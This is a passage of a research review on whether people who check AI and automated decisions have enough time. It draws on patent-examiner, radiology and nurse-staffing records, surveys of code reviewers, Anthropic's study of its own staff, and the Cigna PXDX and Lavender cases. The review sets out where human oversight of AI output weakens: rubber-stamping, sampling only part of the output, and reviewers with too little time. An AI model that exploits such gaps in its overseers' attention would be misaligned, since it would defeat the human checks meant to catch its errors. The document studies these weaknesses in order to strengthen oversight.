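The paper argues for a position and does not test the combination. Together the measures could take too much time, even if each takes little. For example, a reviewer with 100 four-minute cases spends 400 minutes of a 480-minute day on them. A half-minute delay per case adds 50 minutes, five planted cases add more than 20, and a five-minute break every hour adds 40. The total is over 510 minutes, before any second reading or practice without AI. An employer who adopts all of these measures has to reduce the caseload or hire more reviewers, or the reviewer will make up the time by reading less.

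Another untested proposal would give reviewers fewer cases when they are busy with other work. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe it for a submarine technician who runs the combat system and would also review cyber-security alerts. Software would estimate the technician's workload from data that the vessel already records, without sensors on the body. More than 15 nearby vessels, an open torpedo tube, or three manoeuvres within an hour would count as high load. The system would then handle more low-value alerts itself and show the technician only the riskiest step of an important one.

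Saketos and colleagues' moving threshold responds to the number of cases waiting, whereas Conklin and colleagues' responds to everything else the reviewer has to do. That could matter for anyone who reviews alongside another job. The danger is that the system hides alerts when an attack would do the most harm. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of attack separately and show the technician more alerts when it is high, whatever the workload. The system would also keep every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly send the technician some cases regardless of the estimate.

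Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that such data can predict when people review badly, but they call it "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The thresholds are also provisional. To test the claim, they would need to compare the estimates with the errors technicians miss at quiet and busy times. The audit also needs someone with time to read what the system hid, and on a submarine that person may be the same technician.

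## What records of other review work show about time and staffing

Patent offices, radiology departments and hospitals kept records of skilled work under pressure long before people reviewed AI. These records cover thousands of professionals and decisions with real consequences, unlike the short experiments on time pressure. People spend longer on hard cases, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of time from the effect of difficulty, but some of the records help to do this. When a patent examiner is promoted, the hours allowed per case fall for easy and hard cases alike, so a change in the examiner's decisions is more likely to come from the lost time.

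### Patent examiners who get less time after promotion

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious by searching earlier patents and publications and comparing them with what the applicant claims. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office spend an average of 19 hours on an application. The office sets the time allowed according to the technical field and the examiner's pay grade, and each promotion shortens it by 10–15%. An examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7 for the same application.

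Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study the effect of review time. They examined more than a million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so an examiner who was always lenient couldn't produce the result. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners were not simply getting better inventions.

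The hours and grant rates in this table come from an earlier draft by Frakes and Wasserman, and the last column from the final version:

| Pay grade | Hours per application (AI inventions) | Grant rate, compared with GS-7 | Share of patents also allowed in Europe and Japan, compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 points | −2.4 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | −4.8 |
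| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.1 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | −7.0 |

The 19-point rise is the highest of their estimates, and the lowest is about 10 points. Both are large compared with the overall grant rate of 68%.

Patent law helps explain why examiners with less time grant more patents, rather than just making more mistakes of both kinds. An application counts as valid until the examiner gives a reason to reject it, so a rejection requires a search and a written argument, while a grant requires almost no justification. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner has to piece together several earlier sources, fell the most after promotions.

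To judge the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points (about 16%) less likely to be granted in both Europe and Japan than those granted by GS-7 examiners.

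That average understates how weak the extra patents probably were. Suppose an examiner at first grants 55 applications in 100, and 44% of those inventions also succeed in both Europe and Japan. After several promotions, the examiner grants 70, and 37% of those succeed in both places. That makes about 24 successes before and 26 after, so only about two of the 15 extra patents passed the stricter check in Europe and Japan.

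### Other explanations for the patent result

Promotion changes how much supervision examiners get as well as their time allowance. Examiners at the top two levels can sign some or all of their decisions without a senior colleague's approval, so they may grant more because nobody checks those decisions. Patent Progress (2018), a patent policy site, describes work by Blatt and Huang that found an effect of checking. The share of decisions that were grants fell from about 32.5% to 27.5% while supervisors were reviewing examiners' work to decide on a promotion, then rebounded. The time allowance follows the pay grade, so it presumably stayed the same when the checking began.

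The table suggests that formal oversight can't be the whole explanation, because 13.5 points of the 19-point change in grant rates and 6.3 points of the 7-point change in quality appeared before examiners could sign anything alone. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight before then, but argue that this would not explain why obviousness rejections fell most.

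Experience is another possible explanation for the higher grant rates. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners cite less prior art and grant more patents. But Frakes and Wasserman find that grant rates jump at each promotion and eventually decline while an examiner stays at the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, the rate is more than 5 points below its level on arrival. If examiners simply became more lenient with age, or with the pay rises they receive within a grade, the rate would keep rising. The decline also suggests that people partly adapt to having less time per application, although this takes years.

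*Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019) gives a more favourable view of senior examiners. It is a thesis whose author worked at the patent office and had access to its internal data. One co-written chapter looks at why senior examiners allow applications at the first decision more often. It studies amendments in which the examiner changes the application so that it can be allowed at once, instead of rejecting it and waiting for a reply. The chapter attributes most of this increase with seniority to learning and finds no loss of quality from it, so some fast approvals reflect skill. But it also finds a difference in quality between junior examiners and those at GS-14, and first decisions are only part of the process.

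This is good evidence that less time makes examiners approve more, and that many of the extra approvals are mistakes. The size of the effect is less certain because looser supervision probably accounts for some of it.

### Whether more time would be worth the money

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant 40,000–45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a beginner. With a fixed budget, the office would also review fewer applications, and inventors would wait longer. They roughly calculate that the savings on later lawsuits would more than cover the extra salaries. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that this assumes both that the office could hire more examiners of similar quality and that the pattern seen around promotions also holds elsewhere.

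The patent office still gives senior examiners less time than junior ones. According to *Intellectual Property* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, a junior examiner may get 30.2 hours for an application about fishing lures, more than double what the most senior examiners get. In focus groups, nearly 50 randomly selected examiners said they put output before quality.

GAO also found that the office's checks on its examiners probably overstate the quality of their work. Supervisors don't have to pick cases at random and can leave some errors out of an examiner's evaluation. An examiner can pass when every case the supervisor looked at contained an error. An organisation with checks like these could shorten its reviews and see no change in its quality figures.

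### How fast radiologists read

Radiologists read a scan in minutes, so their tasks are closer in length to those of most AI reviewers. The evidence on reading speed is thin. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. It also cites work in which errors rose significantly once radiologists read more than 20 large CT scans (chest, abdomen and pelvis) a day. It gives no sample size for either result and no baseline miss rate for the 25% increase.

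If the 25% is a relative increase, a radiologist who misses 4 findings in 100 at normal speed would miss 5 at double speed. The radiologist would also read twice as many scans an hour, and so miss two and a half times as many findings in that hour, even though the added risk to each patient looks tolerable. In the same article's survey of 35 radiologists in southern France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves an average of less than 12 minutes for each.

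Large sets of records mostly compare shifts rather than reading speeds. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* summarises one comparison of "major discrepancies", which are serious disagreements about what an image shows. For X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT, the rate was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. This is one extra case in 10,000, which would be statistically significant only with roughly a million readings. The gap was wider for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, at 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight. Another study in the review found that errors happened nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between ten and twelve hours. Night and day shifts differ in sleep, staffing and the kind of patient, so none of these figures isolates the effect of time per image.

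Smaller studies tend to find no difference between shifts, but they could easily miss one. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen et al., 2023) reports 67 missed findings in 1,006 X-rays, or 6.7%, with no significant difference between morning, evening and night. If each shift had a third of the X-rays, one shift's miss rate could be more than 50% higher than another's without the difference reaching significance. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* covers 8,338 emergency reports by 14 people. Seniors corrected 25% of the daytime reports and 22% of the night reports. The lower rate at night could mean that the juniors did better or that the seniors checked less carefully.

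Error rates in these studies run from about one in a thousand to one in four, mainly because the researchers counted different things. For example, *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives two well-known figures. Radiologists make an error in about 4% of all the studies they read in ordinary practice, but in one investigation they got 33% of the images that contained an abnormality wrong. The second figure is closer to a miss rate, because most images are normal and a radiologist can be right about those without looking very closely.

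### When hospital staff speed up, and when they can't

The waiting-time formula assumes that people work at a constant speed. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested this with records from two hospital jobs, moving patients around the building and caring for patients after heart and chest surgery. Staff in both jobs worked faster when the load rose. A 10% increase in load shortened the stay of surgical patients by two days. But after long periods of heavy load, staff slowed down again, and more of the surgical patients died.

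In Kremer and de Véricourt's laboratory experiment, by contrast, participants adjusted too little to the length of the queue. Hospital staff may feel pressure from colleagues, managers and patients who need the bed, which imaginary cases don't create. A stable backlog is therefore weak evidence of adequate capacity, because the team may be keeping up only by spending less time on each case.

*Past the Point of Speeding Up* finds that as hospital beds fill, patients' stays first get longer, then shorter as staff hurry, and then longer again when staff can no longer compensate by working harder. A manager who saw only the middle stage might conclude that pressure makes a team efficient. By the paper's calculations, bringing in flexible staff at the busiest times could have saved the hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

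Deaths seem to follow a different pattern from length of stay. *Stress on the Ward* (Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes, 2015) found that they stay fairly stable as a hospital fills up and then rise sharply. The study covered 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions in 83 German hospitals, and the sharp rise began at 92.5% occupancy, according to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School (2014). About 17% of the patients were in a hospital above that level at some point in their first week. High occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among these patients, according to *The Tipping Point* in Becker's Hospital Review.

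Kuntz and colleagues argue that a hospital's reserves, such as managers who can step in and slack in the schedule, absorb the first part of a surge. Once these run out, front-line staff have to ration care, and stress makes them more prone to error. In Lee and colleagues' air traffic experiment, however, errors rose in a straight line with no sudden jump. The two results are compatible if individuals get worse gradually and an organisation's reserves mask the decline until those reserves run out.

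Such a threshold makes averages misleading. A hospital that is 85% full on average, with typical daily swings of 5 points either way, would be above 92.5% on about 24 days a year, but a monthly report of average occupancy would not show those days.

These are observational data, and a full hospital may have sicker patients, for example during a flu outbreak. Occupancy measures the share of beds filled, not the share of time nurses were busy, so 92.5% can't serve as a target for reviewers' utilisation. In an interview, *Hospital Safety Tipping Point Reached At Well Below Full Occupancy*, Kuntz recommends flexible capacity, which the team estimates can save up to 40% of the cost of a fully staffed bed at a similar level of safety.

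### Minimum numbers of nurses

Nurse-to-patient ratios are the best-studied staffing rule. California passed the first well-known ratio law, which hospitals had to meet by 2004. According to India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*, Queensland, Australia, followed in 2016, requiring at least one nurse for every four patients on day shifts. Queensland's rule covered only some hospitals, so researchers could compare them with hospitals it didn't cover.

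*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 hospitals where the law required a nurse-to-patient ratio with 28 where it did not. The study used the records of about 232,000 patients from before the requirement began and 257,000 from two years after, and a survey of 17,010 nurses about staffing. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with the ratio and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could be due to chance. The odds of readmission within a week stayed level in the hospitals with the ratio and rose by 6% in the others. Stays got shorter in both groups, but more so in the hospitals with the ratio.

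McHugh and colleagues also estimated that having one fewer patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, 7% lower odds of readmission and 3% shorter stays. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

The two sets of figures don't quite match. The changes of −11% and +7% mean that the odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the comparison hospitals. At 7% per patient, a fall that large would require two and a half fewer patients per nurse. The actual change was probably smaller, because among the 36 hospitals with reliable staffing data, the share with more than 4.5 patients per nurse fell only from 83% to 58%. Either the 7% is too low, which its wide margin of error allows, or something else also improved in the hospitals with the ratio. The government chose those hospitals rather than assigning them at random.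 Queensland Health, which runs them, paid for part of the research.

Other studies mostly agree that deaths rise when there are fewer nurses. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* describes as typical a 6% rise in the odds of death for each extra patient per nurse, though it notes that many politicians and hospital managers still dispute the implications. *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality* compares each ward with its own average, so permanent differences between wards can't explain its results. Among 138,133 patients, each day with fewer registered nurses than usual raised the risk of death by 3%.

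In that study, high numbers of nursing assistants were also associated with more deaths. Hospitals may send assistants to wards that are already in trouble, or assistants may be a poor replacement for nurses. A staffing rule based only on headcount can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither could a rule that counts reviewers without considering what they are qualified to decide.

*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a more recent study in Catalonia, reports a much bigger effect. Patients who got at least 90% of the nursing hours they needed had a 59% lower risk of death than the rest. Staffing alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The average patient got only about two thirds of the hours needed, so the well-covered patients were unusual and may have differed in other ways.

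Some critics accept that nurses matter but doubt that a legal minimum ratio, which doesn't itself train more nurses, is enough. Medical Xpress (2021) quotes a comment on the Queensland results by Amanda Ullman and Patricia Davidson, who want such rules to be part of a broader workforce plan.

### What carries over to reviewing AI

None of these workers started from a machine's answer that was usually right. A patent examiner starts from an applicant's argument, knows that the applicant wants a patent, and refuses about a third of applications. The examiner therefore has much more reason to stay suspicious than someone who reviews an AI system that is right 99% of the time. Like the time-pressure experiments, these records can't show whether a shortage of time would do less harm or more when people review such a system.

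The patent result applies best to reviews where approving is easier than objecting. Many review screens let people approve with one click but ask for a reason if they reject. A shortage of time should then push reviewers towards approval, as it did with the patent examiners. If the system refuses any action that nobody approves in time, as in Besanson's design, a shortage of time would instead block more acceptable actions.

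The numbers themselves don't carry over. Cutting 45 hours to 23 removes part of a search, while cutting 45 seconds to 23 may remove the reading. Nor does one nurse to four patients say anything about how many AI agents a person can supervise. Nurses give care, and most of what they do for a patient isn't checking somebody else's decision. (Limits on the number of slides that one person may read in cervical screening are a closer parallel, and a later section covers them.)

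The Queensland research is more useful as a model for testing a staffing rule. An organisation could cap the caseload in some of its review teams, leave the others as they are, and compare the errors found in each group over the next year. It would have to count errors the same way in both groups and include those that customers or auditors find.

An organisation is also more likely to pay for more time if it gets the savings. Queensland's public health system paid for the extra nurses and benefited from the shorter stays. The patent office pays its examiners, but the companies that have to fight a bad patent in court bear most of its cost. Many organisations that use AI are in the patent office's position. If a hurried review leads to someone being wrongly refused a loan, for example, the harm falls on that person.

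## What people who check AI output report

Patent and hospital records rarely show what the work was like for reviewers. People who check AI output at work can report whether they feel rushed, which checks they skip and where the pressure comes from, but they can't count the errors they never noticed. Most of these reports come from software developers and office staff, and companies that sell AI tools or advice about them produced much of the research.

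### From drafting to checking

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington (May 2026), describes how AI has shifted work from authors to reviewers. Someone who knows little about a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. The author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and Tate and Yang say these shares have reversed. They draw on an industry panel they held for business students and on conversations with organisations, so the figures are impressions rather than measurements.

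The shares of time spent on writing and reviewing could reverse even if each review took no longer than before. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, review goes from 20% of the total time to 80%. The problem is volume, because an author who once wrote one report a day could now produce 16, which would take 32 hours to review. Tate and Yang report that reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

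Reviewers also worry that overloaded experts may resign, and that the junior colleagues who replace them may be readier to trust the AI and sign off quickly. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn the work well enough to check it.

### Reviewing code at a large software company

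Programmers usually propose changes to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change goes in. Newman, Bird and colleagues asked reviewers at a large software company how AI had changed this work (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

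The researchers first interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026 they emailed a survey to 28,130 people, picked at random from those who had recently commented on code, and used answers from 2,590 of them, a response rate of 9%. The typical respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week.

| Since colleagues began writing code with AI | Agreed, or said more | Disagreed, or said less |
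|---|---|---|
| Reviews focus more on design and purpose | 71% | 14% |
| Pull requests are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is difficult | 56% | 22% |
| Review is mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewers feel pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |

The interviews suggest that the pressure comes from colleagues, merge quotas and managers' time estimates. One developer said that some colleagues are in a rush and "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and interviewees thought performance reviews might give such numbers more weight than other work. A quota like this rewards people for adding to the review queue but not for clearing it. A third developer complained that managers who expect AI to finish a job in 40 minutes leave the review out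 of their estimate.

Each review may also need more thought than before. Almost half of respondents (49%) said they more often met authors who couldn't explain their own changes, while 26% said the opposite. Reviewers used to read faster when they knew the author usually wrote working code. One now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's, because the author may not have read it. In queueing terms, both the arrival rate and the time a careful review takes have gone up.

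AI review tools had not solved the problem. The 82% of respondents who had used AI to help them review were slightly more likely than the rest to find it hard to keep up. Overloaded people may be more likely to use these tools, so this doesn't show that the tools slow anyone down.

Newman and colleagues also asked people to pick the two most helpful measures from those they had seen in use. About two thirds of those who had seen authors check their own work before submitting it picked that measure. Only about a third of those who had seen their team assign more people or hours to review picked that one. But when asked about reviewers' own habits, people put setting aside more time in a tie for first with being selective about what to read closely. Reviewers seem to value extra time but to prefer receiving better work to begin with. These are opinions about what helps, and nobody counted the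 errors that got through.

### How much code is waiting

Figures on review delays are harder to establish. In *The 2026 Agentic Coding Report Is Out*, newsletter writer rikngeek relays that teams that use AI heavily finish 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, while review time has risen by 91%. That works out to about 64% more pull requests per finished task than before.

"Review time" here could mean the minutes someone spends reading each request or the time from submission to approval. In the first case, total reading time has almost quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91 = 3.8), which few teams could manage without many more reviewers. In the second, the number of requests open at once has almost quadrupled, because that number equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each request stays open. The second meaning is more plausible, and it would be compatible with reviewers spending less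 time on each request. To know whether its reviewers have enough thinking time, a company needs to log waiting and reading separately.

A company facing such a backlog may stop relying on human reviewers. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized firm that told its staff to double their output with AI. The review load grew along with the output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Some of the extra code may not be worth reading carefully. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses from code reviewers, 61% called low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers a problem, though only 26% called them a major one.

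Reviewers can't easily tell which requests contain faulty code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses what practitioners have written about the subject, finds that AI code tends to look clean and polished whether or not it is right. One developer felt more drained after a few hours of reading it than after twice as long writing code. Such comments help explain why review is tiring, but they can't show how common the feeling is, because people with a complaint are more likely to write about it.

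### Hours spent minding AI tools

The most widely quoted figure on this kind of work comes from *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, through its Work AI Institute. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the survey covered 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. The sample matches the national populations by age, gender and income, but has larger shares of senior people, technology staff and AI users than the workforce as a whole. The account of the method gives no response rate.

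Workers estimated that AI saves them 11 hours a week and that they spend 6.4 hours on what the report calls "botsitting". They spend only 2.2 of those hours supervising outputs, or about 26 minutes a working day. They spend 2.3 hours giving the AI background information and 1.7 hours debugging, which they find the most exhausting. Most are checking answers they asked for themselves, unlike moderators or claims reviewers, who work through a queue.

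The report's other headline figure is that 69% of AI users admit to passing on AI work they haven't verified, don't fully understand or couldn't defend. However, the behaviours listed under this heading include using tools the employer hasn't approved (38%) and blaming AI for one's own mistakes (28%), neither of which means that someone skipped a check. Two other answers come closer to failed review, with 41% saying they sometimes deliver AI work they couldn't explain if asked and 12% saying they pass on output they believe is wrong.

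Among workers who felt worn out by AI, 95% admitted to at least one of these behaviours, compared with 55% of the others. Hinds and colleagues describe a cycle in which tired people take shortcuts, which create more repair work for everyone. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the tiredness came first. The researchers also found that people who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent a larger share of their AI time on botsitting (40%) than those who reported neither or less (33%). Cutting botsitting time could therefore remove useful checks.

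Paul Leonardi, who co-wrote the report, told the Miami Herald in *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools. If he is right, their estimates of 6.4 and 11 hours are also doubtful.

### Mental fatigue

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) calls mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity "brain fry". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced it. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers.

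Oversight appears to be the tiring part of working with AI. People whose AI work required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to passages quoted by Big Medium. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, which features an interview with one of the researchers, reports that people affected by brain fry made 39% more major errors, and that 34% of them intended to quit, compared with 25% of others.

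This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The question attributed the fatigue to AI, so people had to judge what caused their fatigue as well as whether they felt it. The error figure also comes from a survey, and workers can report only the errors they know about. People in badly run jobs might have more AI tools to watch, make more errors and have more reasons to leave, without the tools causing the errors or the reasons to leave. The Work Forward writes that brain fry "generates" errors, but BCG's own summary says only that AI use "may be causing" the exhaustion.

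The 14% is consistent with the 56% of developers who found code review more draining than before. BCG asked about an acute state that some people described as a fog or a "buzzing" in the head, and ordinary tiredness is more common.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Usage logs avoid some of the problems of relying on memory. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, they used employment records, AI usage data, staff surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

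Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Meta-work means building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring their work. The figure counts sessions, not hours, and doesn't show that people check more carefully. Some of these tools may let people read less.

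Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, before correcting any of it. Most supervision must therefore rely on samples, summaries or automated checks, as it does for the developers described earlier, who use several coding agents.

Agents spent 80% of their session time waiting for a person. In the earlier example, where each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person would have to run about 20 agents for them to wait that much of the time. A simpler explanation is that agents also wait while their users are in meetings, and the median employee's meeting time had risen by 20% in a year.

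Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that they don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that has stopped to ask a question does no harm while it waits. If a company treats that wait as waste, it gives employees a reason to answer faster. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible.

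### Where reports and experiments differ

Some developers feel pressed for time and review less thoroughly than they want, which fits the experimental results well. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzle, people who saw the AI's advice first followed more of its flawed recommendations under time pressure. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said that many people "just rubber stamp" pull requests, and most of Anthropic's testers similarly approved a dangerous command. A chief information and security officer interviewed for TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026) is building AI agents to review other agents, so that people see only the work that needs them.

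Reports and experiments differ on quality. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said that it had made them worse. Another 47% figure, for those who more often fell short of the review they wanted to do, can also be true because that question was about reviewing since colleagues began to write code with AI, while the 78% were judging AI as a reviewing aid. Different people, mostly assigned at random, answered the two questions. If both groups are typical, at least a third of reviewers find review more draining and also think that AI has made them better at it.

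Reviewers may be right about their own checking, but their opinion is weak evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers were usually confident in code that still contained a hidden fault. Still, 46% of reviewers worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

Tiredness is an equally poor guide to accuracy. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, the students who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it. A team that reports less fatigue after a change of software may likewise have stopped checking the output. Complaints do not always mean that the caseload is too high, since the university tutors found even a manageable amount of review tedious.

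Survey results also depend on who answers. Developers with heavy review loads told Newman and colleagues that they kept seeing the same mistakes and that authors mishandled their comments. In the random sample, more people reported a decrease in these problems than an increase. Interviewing only the busiest reviewers would have given the wrong impression of the company as a whole.

When only 9% of people respond, results from even a random sample can be far off. If drained reviewers were twice as likely as others to answer, because they had something to say, the true share who find review more draining would be 39% instead of 56%. If they were half as likely to answer, because they had no time for surveys, it would be 72%.

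## Cases in which reviewers had little time or support

Surveys record how reviewers feel about rushed checks, but seldom what happened to the people affected. In a few cases, journalists and accident investigators have traced the consequences, which range from unpaid medical bills to deaths. Their evidence varies in strength, from company spreadsheets to the memories of anonymous officers.

### Cigna's bulk denials

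In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage rules and use medical judgement. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, were refusing claims without opening the patient's file.

Cigna's PXDX system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked whether the test or procedure on each claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial, and a doctor signed off on the denials in batches. PXDX was a simple matching program, but the doctors were in the same position as people who review an AI system's decisions. A doctor who used to work at Cigna told reporters that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds.

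The investigation's best-known figure is an average of 1.2 seconds per case. It comes from internal Cigna spreadsheets covering two months of 2022, when doctors refused more than 300,000 claims. Doctors could approve denials in batches with one signature, so the average doesn't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. The former doctor's pace of 50 denials in 10 seconds works out to 0.2 seconds per case.

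ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna timed the reviews, but the times can be checked against the number of cases per doctor. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, the average would have been less than ten seconds per claim, which is too little time to read a medical file.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would take 20,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 60 doctors over the two months. Four minutes was Cigna's target in early 2022 for another kind of review, in which doctors decide whether to approve expensive care in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues saying they couldn't do a good job in that time, according to a ProPublica follow-up reposted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public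 health insurance.

Cigna had a financial reason not to pay for longer reviews. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying without review, and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refused claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Careful review would therefore have cost more than it saved, so without one-second denials, Cigna would realistically have paid the claims.

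A wrong denial is usually discovered only if the patient appeals, and Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test was the way to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had consulted the records and still made a poor decision, so reading the file would not have prevented every error.

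Nobody knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed denials of care that needs advance approval. If 5% of the PXDX patients had appealed and 80% of them had won, Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials, upheld 3,000 and faced no challenge to the other 285,000. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80% rate can't be applied to the denials that weren't appealed.

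Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was created to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* called the report a "mischaracterization". But Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

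Two Cigna members sued the company in a proposed class action in California in 2023, The Hospitalist reports. They argue that Cigna broke a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". In March 2025 the court let part of the case go ahead. Some states have since passed laws on such reviews (see the next section).

### Lavender and the 20-second check

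The Israeli army used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected members of armed groups, and so as possible bombing targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, describes the system from the accounts of anonymous intelligence officers. Previously, the army had allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

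Early in the war, the army didn't require officers to find out why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. According to Longreads (2024), one officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams quotes another officer, identified as B., as saying that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds". These are officers' recollections of their own habits, so they are weaker evidence than Cigna's spreadsheets.

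The officers' check of the target's sex could not catch most of the errors. According to an opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), about 10% of the people Lavender marked were marked by mistake, for example because they had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a phone number. Suppose officers checked 1,000 names, of which 100 were wrong, and 10 of those 100 were women. The check would remove the 10 women and miss the 90 men. Spending 20 minutes on each check would still miss those 90 men, because being male is no evidence of belonging to Hamas.

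More time could have helped only if officers had also examined the intelligence. Checking 10,000 names takes about 56 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 3,300 hours at 20 minutes each. The army may have relaxed the check because there were so many names, although it could have marked fewer people instead.

Abraham also reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender after officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. The army therefore had an estimated error rate of about one name in ten, which was a strong reason to check each name.

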